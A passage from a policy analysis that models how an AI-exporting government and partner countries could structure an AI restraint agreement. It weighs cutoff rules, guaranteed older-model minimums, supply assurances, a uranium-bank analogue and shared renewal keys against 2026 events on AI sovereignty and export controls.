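The value of joining matters more if the partner has to give something up first. If it loses 40 at the start by closing laboratories and forgoing trade, it will sign only if it thinks the risk of an arbitrary cutoff is below about 4 percent a quarter, or 15 percent a year. Governments that think the risk is higher would stay out, but the provider could easily overlook this because the partners that did sign would mostly keep enforcing.

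These figures probably exaggerate the harm from an episode like June's, which lasted 18 days, because every cutoff in the model is permanent. A risk of 10 percent a quarter is also pessimistic, since it means losing access after two and a half years on average. But a government that recently saw an ally lose access overnight may prefer a pessimistic estimate.

### What governments asked for in 2026

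As with satellite navigation, many governments began looking for a replacement for American AI without waiting for a cutoff. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) counted about 40 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in roughly 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. The European Commission and Canada announced plans for alternatives to the big American suppliers in the first days of June, before the order to Anthropic.

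The order then gave partners an example to point to. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit in France that the order highlighted a need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin, he said sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Carney was asking for two different things, since a country with secure access to American models has less need to build its own.

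At the G7 summit, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences (The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, also met Anthropic's chief executive. But the leaders' meeting with the AI companies was inconclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

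The White House runs a "trusted partner" programme, but it is for companies that want to use the most advanced models before their public release. The rules for joining seem unclear, judging by the title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

India did better than the G7, though nobody has signed the assurance it received. At a Pax Silica summit in Washington in late June, its delegation raised the fear of an AI "kill switch". S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's electronics and IT ministry, said afterwards that American officials had given an assurance that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, reports this as an "understanding". It would rule out a repeat of the June order, if Washington kept to it. But the wording would still let Washington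 withhold the next model, which could be nearly as bad for an agency that needs the newest cyber-defence tools.

Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration. His "number one ask" was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but Reiners writes that he returned to Brussels without one.

Before joining, the EU had obtained a different informal assurance, that membership would not require it to copy American export controls on chip-making equipment such as ASML's. Bargaining power may explain the difference. Washington cannot easily control the Dutch machines without European help, but it can decide alone who uses American models.

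Other partners wanted a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*) that trusted partners should help set controls, so that they apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". A European Commission spokesman said the EU looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos but would not negotiate over its legislation.

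The Commission's main legislative answer to dependence is its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four assurance levels. The lowest would require a supplier to have infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require the whole supply chain to be under control and free of interference from other countries. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and in some cases replace a foreign service with a European one. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said one aim of the wider package was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

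The lowest level would do almost nothing to achieve that, since an American firm can close accounts in Frankfurt from Seattle. Chavez, who has worked on public policy for Google and Microsoft, doubts that ownership rules will do much better. A European-owned service may still run on American chips, software or models, and Washington can cut off the supply. He expects Europe to spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return.

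Hardly any of this debate was about the dangers that a restraint agreement would address. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after the June order. It finds that many middle powers and emerging economies see large cross-border risks from AI as remote and worry far more about dependence. The order was about a model's dangerous capabilities, yet governments abroad reacted mainly to the American power to switch it off. A provider should therefore not count on partners to place much value on their own share of the extra safety, and it may have to offer them something in return for nearly all the enforcement it gets.

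### Washington's reply

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, thinks countries building their own AI are making a mistake. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he pictures forty governments each pledging to create a national champion, then spending billions on companies that all do the same thing, in markets too small to support even one. He calls the result "synchronized mediocrity" and says a country should aim to invent things that do not yet exist and trade with trusted partners for the rest.

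His example is 5G. The United States had no large maker of the radios and base stations at the core of the network, so American companies bought them from allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run on it.

The cost argument is persuasive, but it doesn't cover what a country should do if the supplier stops supplying, and Reiners complains that Helberg never addresses why Europe wants sovereignty. The 5G example can even support the case for sovereignty. The United States kept China's Huawei out of its networks, although Huawei's equipment was often cheaper, because it did not want to depend on a rival, and several allies are now asking whether they can depend on the United States.

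Helberg also warns against "hoarding a model that will be obsolete within the year". The warning is about right for cyber defence, but not for routine work that an old model can keep doing.

A State Department cable of 18 February, signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, reportedly told American diplomats to oppose other countries' data-sovereignty rules as a threat to AI and cloud services (Görgen 2026, *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*).

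Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that, under the draft letter of August, countries that joined China's rival initiative would lose their place in the American coalition. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The main reward for members is access to shared AI investment opportunities. Only Kazakhstan, an important source of critical minerals, belonged to both camps.

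The letter is a mild example of hold-up. The 35 governments signed an "AI Opportunity Statement" in June, and two months later Washington was preparing to tell them that cooperation also meant staying out of a Chinese organisation. They had given up very little by then, so they could still withdraw. A partner that had closed its AI programme would find it harder to refuse.

### Building a model at home

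A country could try to train its own frontier model. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", RUSI reports.

After the June order, Australia's Defence Minister, Richard Marles, said that the country should "build some agency" in AI. An article from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney argues that this should not mean building a frontier model. It cites a forecast that training one will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have together put billions into domestic AI, but none has a model that matches the leading American or Chinese ones. The article recommends that Australia instead invest in critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data, where it has more to offer.

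The centre studies the United States and favours a close alliance, so it may be inclined to prefer American models, but its record of other countries' attempts is still hard to dismiss. It also accepts that dependence has drawbacks. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, and the article warns of a long queue for later models.

In the compliance model, a national AI model improves a partner's fallback only if it beats the open-weight models that anyone can download. A government could spend a billion dollars on a model slightly worse than Kimi and be no safer than before. The spending makes more sense for a country that refuses to use Chinese models or fears that Chinese companies will stop publishing their best weights.

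Adapting an open-weight model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Singapore's national programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and other regional projects focus on languages that the big companies serve badly.

Several countries could also share the cost of a frontier model. The EU and Canada have explored working together on alternatives to American AI, and Canada has offered to help other middle powers do the same. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects such a "third stack" to face serious difficulties. The members would have to agree on common standards and buy together, and Washington might offer some of them separate deals to stop the project.

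### Access without ownership

In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026), a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the AI company Sakana AI, proposes that countries instead protect themselves by learning to test many models and switch between them quickly. Restricting any one model would then achieve little, so a government would have less reason to try. He also wants allies to press Washington to preserve their access, and to build up their own safety institutes so they can judge for themselves which models are useful and safe.

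Switching would have helped in June, but sanctions on a whole government would cut off its access to every American model at once. To guard against that, a partner needs at least one model that comes from outside the United States or that it runs on its own machines.

India combines several of these approaches. According to Chavez, its government maintains a collection of domestic data, provides subsidised computing power from several suppliers and funds models in Indian languages. American chips and tools remain central to all three efforts. A cutoff would still hurt India, but it would have people, data and some working models to fall back on.

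The Australian article recommends lobbying for better access. It suggests that trusted allies should get the most powerful models first, or that vetted organisations and security agencies should get models the public cannot use. Britain was reportedly already asking for a place on a list of approved countries.

A provider has good reason to welcome such requests, because it has more leverage over a partner with secure access than over one with a stronger fallback. For example, a partner might face a 10 percent risk of an arbitrary cutoff each quarter and have a fallback worth 4. It could spend money to raise its fallback to 6, or the provider could convince it that the risk is only 2 percent.

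When enforcement costs 2.5, a better fallback and a lower risk are worth almost the same to the partner. Its total prospects, from the agreement and the fallback together, rise from 104 to about 130 with the better fallback, before subtracting the cost of that fallback, and to about 131 with the lower risk. The ceiling on enforcement costs differs much more, at 3.0 with the better fallback and 5.2 with the lower risk. A provider that refuses to reassure its partners therefore pushes them towards improving their fallback, the response that most weakens the provider's position.

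### Having something the provider needs

A partner can also make a cutoff damaging to the provider, even without building any AI. The Netherlands has this counter-leverage through ASML, Kazakhstan through its minerals, Brazil through its cheap energy for data centres, and India through its large market and valuable local data.

Chavez sees some scope in Pax Silica for partners to have control of their own. If they only buy complete packages of American technology, Washington keeps control. If they make parts of the supply chain themselves, the members need each other to keep it running, and cutting off one member also hurts others. He accepts that not every partner can make such parts.

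According to the Stanford programme's memo, counter-leverage may also be a "depreciating asset", because a country may be able to use it only once before its customers find other suppliers. How soon they find them depends on what the country sells. Many countries could host a data centre, but a new mine takes years to open, and no company other than ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

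Counter-leverage is a problem for a restraint agreement because it protects a partner that shirks as well as one that enforces. Suppose a partner's minerals reduce the risk of an arbitrary cutoff from 10 to 5 percent a quarter. Suppose also that the quarterly chance of the provider detecting and punishing shirking falls from 50 to 25 percent, because the provider often decides that punishing the partner isn't worth a quarrel.

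The ceiling then drops from 4.5 to 4.2, and the value of joining rises from 24 to 36. The provider gives up a little leverage over this partner and makes it much more willing to sign. This works only if there is still a real chance of punishment. If cutting off the partner would always harm the provider too much, the ceiling would be zero.

The trading country with the busy port is in a stronger position than it looks, because the provider needs its customs inspections and the country can stop them at any time. A poor country with few chips and little smuggling to police has nothing the provider badly needs, so it would have to rely on promises.

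### What would weights secure?

Governments use the word "sovereignty" for at least three aims: keeping services running during a dispute, protecting data from foreign courts and intelligence agencies, and having jobs, skills and successful companies at home. These require different measures, so a partner that asks for model weights in the name of sovereignty may achieve only one or two of these aims.

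Holding a model's weights helps partners most with continuity of service. A hospital with its own copy of a model, its own chips and capable engineers can keep summarising patient notes even if the US government cuts off access. It would not get later versions or security fixes, though, and it could not rely on computers rented from an American cloud company.

Transferred weights can also protect a partner's data, depending on who runs the computers. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can make an American company hand over data it controls, even data stored in Europe. Chavez notes that Microsoft, in its report for the second half of 2025, disclosed a case in which it handed over a European business customer's content. If the partner's own staff run the model on the partner's own servers, no American company has the data to hand over. Intelligence agencies could still try to break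 in or tap the network.

But a government doesn't need a frontier model's weights to protect its data. An open-weight model on the same servers would do that just as well. Encryption can also help protect data on a foreign service if only the customer holds the key, though it works better for stored files than for text that a model has to read.

Weights contribute least to industrial policy. Local companies could adapt the model and sell services built on it, but they would not learn how to train the next model from the finished weights. A free American model might also take customers away from local developers. A government that wanted an AI industry would probably gain more from chips, training for engineers or a place in the supply chain.

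Europeans disagree about which aim comes first. The Atlantic Council (2026) describes a dispute over whether sovereignty requires European ownership or only closer control where the risks are greatest. Some experts want to break away from American companies, while most member governments have pointed to the lack of local alternatives.

Chavez suggests a test to distinguish the aims. If Washington accepted binding limits on cutoffs and access to data, and American services still could not qualify for the EU's higher assurance levels, he would conclude that the levels were really industrial policy. His former employers would benefit from that argument, and binding limits might still leave Europeans with reasonable doubts about a future president. Nobody can run the test yet, because the United States has not offered the EU such limits. Viola's request in Washington is some evidence that Europe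 values continuity for its own sake. An official who cared only about promoting European companies would have had little reason to make access to American models the top priority.

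## Which arrangements protect partners and keep leverage?

An unconditional guarantee of access, of the kind Viola sought in Washington, would protect Europe fully and leave the United States nothing to withhold. A useful guarantee has to prevent cutoffs that a partner did nothing to cause, but still let the provider punish a partner that neglects enforcement. Governments could try written rules for cutoffs, a minimum that the partner always keeps, promises of continued supply, or a switch that several states control together. Each option can be judged by how much leverage it leaves, how well it protects the partner from an arbitrary cutoff, and what would stop the provider from breaking its word.

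### Rules for cutoffs

Chavez proposed rules in July 2026, nine days after Lutnick lifted the order against Anthropic's models, that would let the US government cut off an ally or trusted partner only on listed grounds. These include evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users, a serious security breach and stealing model weights. The government would have to give notice, name the legal power it was using, and let the partner fix the problem first. At present it can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice". A separate track would allow faster action in narrowly defined emergencies. The government would have to take lesser steps, such as slowing service, before a full cutoff, and even then AI that supports essential public services such as health care would keep running.

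A restraint agreement would also have to list neglect of enforcement duties as a ground for withdrawing access, because a customs service that quietly stops searching containers has not diverted anything itself. The agreement would have to define neglect by things outsiders can count.

The June order shows why someone other than the provider has to interpret the list. According to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026), the Commerce Department relied partly on a regulation against exports that support military intelligence in a few countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Yet the order applied to users from every foreign country. A government that interprets the list itself can probably find a listed ground for most situations.

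Giving notice before a cutoff reduces the provider's leverage only slightly. In the compliance model with no arbitrary cutoffs, three months' notice lowers the ceiling on enforcement costs from 5.4 to 5.2. Three months could be enough for a hospital to connect its software to another AI model and test it.

Rules against arbitrary cutoff can even increase the provider's leverage if partners believe them. A partner that expects a 10 percent risk of arbitrary cutoff each quarter has a ceiling of 4.5. If it believes the rules reduce that risk to 2 percent, the ceiling rises to 4.9, even with a quarter's notice. With enforcement costs of 2.5, the value of joining also rises, from 24 to 51. The provider gains leverage as long as the rules bring the perceived risk below about 5 percent.

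But the chance to fix a problem needs a limit. Suppose a partner caught shirking can always keep its access by enforcing properly for the next quarter. It could then shirk until the next warning, which takes two quarters on average, enforce for one quarter and start again. The provider would get proper enforcement only a third of the time. If the provider gave only one warning every four years, the same tactic would lead to about two quarters of neglect in every eighteen.

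The agreement could also require the partner to make up skipped inspections. Because the provider catches only half of all neglect, the partner would have to carry out slightly more than two inspections for each one it was caught skipping for neglect to stop being worthwhile.

Protecting essential services reduces leverage more, because the provider can no longer threaten to withdraw that part of the benefit. If hospitals and similar services account for a sixth of what the partner would lose in a cutoff, exempting them lowers the ceiling by a sixth, from 5.4 to 4.5. If they account for half, the ceiling drops to 2.7. A partner would have a strong incentive to call its whole civil service essential, so the agreement should name the exempt services at the start.

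### What would make the rules last?

Chavez worries most that a president could cancel his proposal. Only Congress can repeal the sanctions and export-control laws it wrote, but a promise to use them sparingly may exist only in an executive order. He calls this "permanent power, temporary restraint". President Biden's 2023 order on AI required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

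Recent practice has moved further from fixed rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The November chip rule gave its targets almost no warning. Morrison Foerster reports that the government put it on public display on 16 November and brought it into force three days later. Some shipments already in transit got a 30-day grace period, but companies in Singapore and Malaysia could comment only after the licence requirements had taken effect.

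Chavez would test his rules first in the American AI Exports Program, which gives selected export packages diplomatic and financial support. Each deal would bind both the government and the companies, and Congress could later turn the terms that worked into law. A statute would be much harder to undo, but someone would still have to apply it. In discussing surveillance rules, Chavez warns that a president may be able to remove the people who judge complaints unless Congress protects them as well as the rules. Members of an American panel that reviewed cutoffs would need the same protection.

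A deposit would give the provider a financial reason to keep its word. Suppose it deposits 40, the value of a year's access, with a neutral bank, which pays the partner if access ends for a reason outside the agreed list. With a 10 percent risk of arbitrary cutoff each quarter, the deposit raises the value of joining from 24 to 50. It doesn't weaken deterrence, because a partner that loses access for shirking gets none of the money. But the payment would not restore a hospital's software, and unless someone independent decided the case, the provider could avoid paying by accusing the partner of neglect.

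The United States once went further and gave up the means of breaking a promise. Chavez writes that after it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal, it committed in 2007 to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Europe was already building Galileo, and the assurance did not change its plans. For AI, the equivalent would be to give partners something that no American official can switch off, before they have paid for a replacement.

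### A guaranteed minimum

Under a guaranteed minimum, the partner always holds the weights of an older model, which can keep its routine services running during a dispute. Its access to the newest models depends on its enforcement.

The minimum has to be good enough to attract the partner, but not so good that the partner no longer wants frontier access. The table compares joining to staying out and relying on a fallback worth 4. It assumes a 10 percent risk of arbitrary cutoff each quarter and enforcement costs of 2.5.

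| Fallback with the minimum | Ceiling on enforcement costs | Value of joining | What the partner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no minimum) | 4.5 | 24 | Enforces |
| 5 | 3.7 | 37 | Enforces |
| 6 | 3.0 | 50 | Enforces |
| 7 | 2.2 | 65 | Shirks |

A minimum that raises the fallback from 4 to 6 doubles the value of joining and still leaves the partner with a reason to enforce. At a fallback of 7, the partner values the agreement even more, but the provider cannot rely on it to enforce.

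These figures assume the provider keeps renewing the minimum even after catching the partner shirking. If the provider delivered one model and never replaced it, the weights would become outdated and the fallback would gradually move back towards 4. The partner therefore still has to trust the provider to send replacements, though it could use its last copy while looking for an alternative.

A better version would renew the minimum during any dispute unless an independent body had found that the partner was shirking. A partner that enforced would get the same protection, while one that shirked would lose future versions of the minimum as well as frontier access, so the ceiling would rise above 4.5 instead of falling. It would be difficult to find a body that both governments would accept.

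The guaranteed minimum also has to be better than what the partner can download for free. Open-weight models are three to nine months behind the frontier, so year-old American weights would add nothing for a government willing to run Kimi, a Chinese model. They would be more useful to an ally that had ruled out Chinese models, though even that ally could download Amazon's Ergo. If a restraint agreement stopped companies from publishing their best weights, a guaranteed minimum could become most partners' main protection.

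Today, many partners would gain more from guaranteed computing power. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht considers how to give importing countries some freedom while they keep using American technology. He suggests that they might take over part of an American-run data centre after a couple of years, when its equipment is no longer the best available, and might also use the hardware to run open-source models. Leicht wants to secure American market share, and he doubts that a stock of chips can give a country real sovereignty, because the country will need replacements and better models. But those limits suit a guaranteed minimum of computing power, because the partner could keep basic services running and would still want what the provider sells next.

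A sealed deployment with expiring keys could not serve as a minimum if only the provider issued the keys, because the provider could stop renewing them. The older model therefore has to be one the provider is willing to see copied. That probably rules out models with strong cyberattack abilities and favours ones suited to translation, records and other routine work.

### The promise to the Emirates

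The clearest American supply assurance covers chips for the United Arab Emirates. A framework agreed in May 2025 and published by the US Department of Commerce includes a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt site, which must meet American security standards. Chavez describes the promise as continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates keep to the security terms.

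The framework called for a joint working group within 30 days, but the group first met in March 2026, ten months later. After the meeting, the State Department called the chip agreements "ironclad", according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reported the first chip arrivals in May.

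In July the Commerce Department turned part of the promise into regulation. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Other companies in the country still need one. Two of the approved companies are Emirati AI firms, which must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The United States is therefore offering these two firms a secure supply of chips while pushing them further under its own law.

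This is probably the closest of all current American arrangements to the bargain with the trading country. The Emirates are a shipping hub, and the security terms mainly require them to stop American technology from reaching banned users. An American export-control officer works there with the local authorities. The data centres will also need new chips for years, so the United States will still have something to withhold.

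But the Emirates cannot be sure which conduct earns the reward. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives several reasons for the better treatment, including the country's commitment to preventing diversion and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. It also notes that the Emirates have reaffirmed their promise to invest in American data centres. An official in Abu Dhabi might reasonably conclude that Washington would overlook careless customs checks while the investment and military help continued. In the compliance model, that belief lowers the chance of punishment, which lowers the ceiling.

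The assurance also gives the Emirates little legal protection. The Commerce Department put the July rule into effect the day it announced it, without asking for public comment, because export-control law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. It could remove the country's status just as quickly. Approved buyers also still face American restrictions on particular uses and users, so Washington could block some sales without changing the list.

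The pressure on Washington to keep its promise is mostly political. Chavez thinks officials have repeated the commitment so publicly that breaking it without a convincing reason would damage the United States. The Emirates also have considerable leverage of their own, including a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. A poorer partner that signed the same text could get a much weaker assurance.

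### What cloud companies can promise

American cloud companies have made their own promises to worried customers. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services, and that it would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that all the relevant contracts now included it.

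Sanctions override private contracts, so unless a judge suspended the order immediately, Microsoft's customers could be without service for the whole lawsuit. They would then depend on the other part of the company's plan.

Microsoft promised to store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend services. In February 2026 it still said it "will store" the copies, so they may not be there yet. A US order could forbid Microsoft to add to the store, help the European partners or send security fixes. The US could not easily recover code already in Switzerland, but it could threaten to sanction any European company that used the code.

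To restore a cloud service, the European partners would need data centres, staff who knew the system, and the customers' data as well as the code. Microsoft's pledge also leaves a gap for AI, because it covers the company's code but does not mention model weights. Many of the models on Microsoft's cloud belong to other companies, which could license them to European partners only if those companies' governments allowed it.

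Services that local companies already run have a better chance of surviving such an order. In France, Capgemini and Orange jointly own Bleu, a cloud that uses Microsoft's products under French control. Delos, an SAP subsidiary, is building a similar service for the German public sector. Microsoft says it is already helping these partners prepare to operate without it. The order could still stop their updates, and they would immediately lose any AI model they reached through an American API.

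These pledges reduce the US government's leverage very little, since they mainly delay a cutoff. They could help a partner more than this suggests. The delay could give it time to move its records, and a company that has promised to sue has a reason to argue with officials before they issue an order.

### How the nuclear fuel bank works

Tarapur depended on fuel that the United States could withhold for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, gives other countries some protection against this by keeping a reserve of enriched uranium that it owns and controls. It stores 90 tonnes, enough to make fuel for a typical power reactor, at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan.

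The IAEA releases uranium only as a last resort. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the supply to a country's power station, and the country must have been unable to buy uranium on the market or from another government. The country must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement. The agency's latest report must have found no diversion of nuclear material, and its governing board must have no open questions about inspections in that country.

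The board approved these criteria in advance, and the agency's director general decides whether a request meets them. The board is told about each request but does not have to vote on it, which makes it harder for a supplier state to block one. The country then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The plant sends the uranium by train to a facility that can turn it into reactor fuel. The country may not enrich the uranium further, resell it or use it for any military purpose.

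The supplier's reason for refusing fuel is not among the criteria. A country that has kept its inspection promises can therefore get uranium even if it has quarrelled with its supplier over trade or a war, but a country under suspicion cannot. This protects partners from arbitrary cutoffs without giving those that shirk their obligations a better fallback. India would not have qualified during the Tarapur dispute, because it refused to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

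No country appears to have drawn on the bank since it opened in October 2019. This is weak evidence about whether the bank works, because suppliers might have seen less point in cutting off a country that could turn to it, or other sellers might have met every need. The bank holds only enough uranium for one reactor, so it could not help much if a large supplier cut off several countries at once.

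The bank also took nine years to set up, from the board's decision in December 2010 to the arrival of the last of the uranium. Nuclear Engineering International reports that donors, including the United States and the Emirates, gave $150 million to cover it for about 20 years. Governments may have found it easier to agree because they had to give up so little. They stressed that the bank would not limit any country's right to make its own fuel (Arms Control Association, 2015). Under a restraint agreement, partners would have to accept that kind of limit.

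### From uranium to weights and keys

A bank of model weights would be much harder to run than a fuel bank. Released weights are never used up, as fuel is, but they do become outdated, whereas the uranium that the IAEA ordered in 2018 is as useful as ever. The bank would therefore need a new deposit every few months, and the provider could make it worthless by ending deposits. It would also be an attractive target for spies, who could copy the file without anyone noticing.

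The expiring keys of a sealed deployment are more like fuel. An international body could hold the renewal keys and issue them to every partner that met criteria fixed in advance. Several states could also share the power to renew, because cryptographers can split a key among, say, five holders so that any three must combine their parts to use it.

Suppose the provider holds one part and four other states hold the rest, so the provider can end access only if at least two of the others also refuse to renew it. Suppose also that each state decides independently, refusing in 80 percent of cases where the partner has shirked and in 20 percent of cases where the provider is acting arbitrarily. Then 97 percent of justified cutoffs go ahead, but only 18 percent of arbitrary ones do. This reduces a 10 percent quarterly risk of arbitrary cutoff to about 2 percent and raises the ceiling from 4.5 to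 5.2.

In practice the other states would influence one another. Close allies might vote with the United States whatever it did, and the partner's neighbours might protect it to keep their trade. But the arrangement can still work if the other states are somewhat reluctant to refuse renewal. If they refused in only half of the justified cases, the ceiling would still be 5.0.

Shared keys protect a partner's access only if the model runs outside the provider's territory. With an ordinary API, the US government can order the company to close the partner's accounts whatever an international panel decides. It can also withhold the next model from a sealed deployment, even if the other states keep the current one running. The provider might have a good reason to act alone, because if someone found a way to extract dangerous help from the model, waiting for three governments to agree could do serious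 harm. The agreement could let the provider suspend access by itself for two weeks and require the others to approve any extension.

The US government would probably resist giving foreign governments this much control, but it has accepted foreign oversight before. In 2006 a newspaper revealed that the US Treasury was obtaining European payment data from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other instructions. Chavez recounts that allied governments then won changes, including European oversight of each request. But SWIFT is a Belgian company, so Europe had more to bargain with than most users of American AI do.

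Belfield has proposed an international AI agency that would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI. Only certified states could import the most advanced chips. If a state shirked, the agency could punish it by withdrawing its certificate. The agreement would protect partners only if it also obliged exporters to sell to every certified state. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or even decades to build, so a partner signing soon would need something simpler.

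| Arrangement | Leverage left | Protection from arbitrary cutoff | What holds the provider to its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for cutoffs | Nearly all, if few services are exempt | Good, if the partner believes the rules | Little at present; a statute or deposit would help |
| Guaranteed minimum | Less as the minimum improves | Good for routine work, poor for cyber defence | The partner already has the weights, but not the renewals |
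| Supply assurance | Most, while the partner needs more deliveries | Weak if policy changes; delivered chips keep working | Reputation and the partner's counter-leverage |
| Company pledges | Nearly all | Some delay, and possibly a usable copy of the code | Contracts, which a government order can override |
| Shared switch | Most, if the other holders will punish shirking | Good for sealed deployments, poor for APIs | The other holders' parts of the key |

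### An agreement for the trading country

The country with the busy port could combine several of these arrangements. Suppose, as before, that access is worth 10 per quarter to it, its own fallback is worth 4, and enforcement costs it 2.5.

The partner country's duties would be regular and countable. Each quarter it would inspect fifty data centres, with foreign observers present at ten that they chose on the day. Its customs officers would check the serial numbers on every declared shipment of AI chips and search an agreed share of other cargo. It would not have to close an AI programme or impose sanctions when it signed. If the provider later wanted a single large concession of that kind, it would give the country separate benefits in return, in stages, and the country could keep them.

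Access would come in three tiers.

| Tier | Who would use it | When it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models, including those for cyber defence | Named government agencies | Reduced after a first finding of neglect, suspended after a second |
| General API access | Ministries, hospitals and companies | After serious or repeated neglect, with 90 days' notice |
| Guaranteed minimum: an older model and the chips to run it | Hospitals, emergency services and basic government work | Never; the provider would replace the model every year |

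Hospitals would use the better models in normal times, switch to the minimum after a cutoff, and practise the switch once a year. This would keep essential services running without the provider losing leverage a second time by exempting them from the cutoff.

A panel would decide whether the country had neglected its duties. Each government would choose one member, and both would have to accept the third. The country would get one warning every four years, with three months to put things right. In an emergency, the provider could suspend its newest models immediately, but only for 14 days unless the panel extended the suspension. The minimum exists partly because the panel could not physically stop Washington from closing an API.

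If the minimum raises the country's fallback to 6 and the country thinks the rules reduce the risk of arbitrary cutoff to 2 percent a quarter, the ceiling is 3.2 and joining is worth 62. If it thinks the rules leave the risk at 10 percent, the ceiling is 2.6 and joining is worth 50. The country would sign and enforce in both cases, though only just in the second. These figures account for the notice period but not for the occasional warning.

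Good inspection is therefore essential. If the observers caught neglect in 35 percent of quarters instead of 50, a country that distrusted the rules would have a ceiling of 2.3 and would shirk.

The terms would also fail for a country that could already download models nearly as good as the provider's. If its fallback were worth 7 without any help, the ceiling would be only 2.4, even with the lower risk of arbitrary cutoff. The provider would then have to ask for less, perhaps thirty inspections a quarter instead of fifty, or offer something the country could not download.
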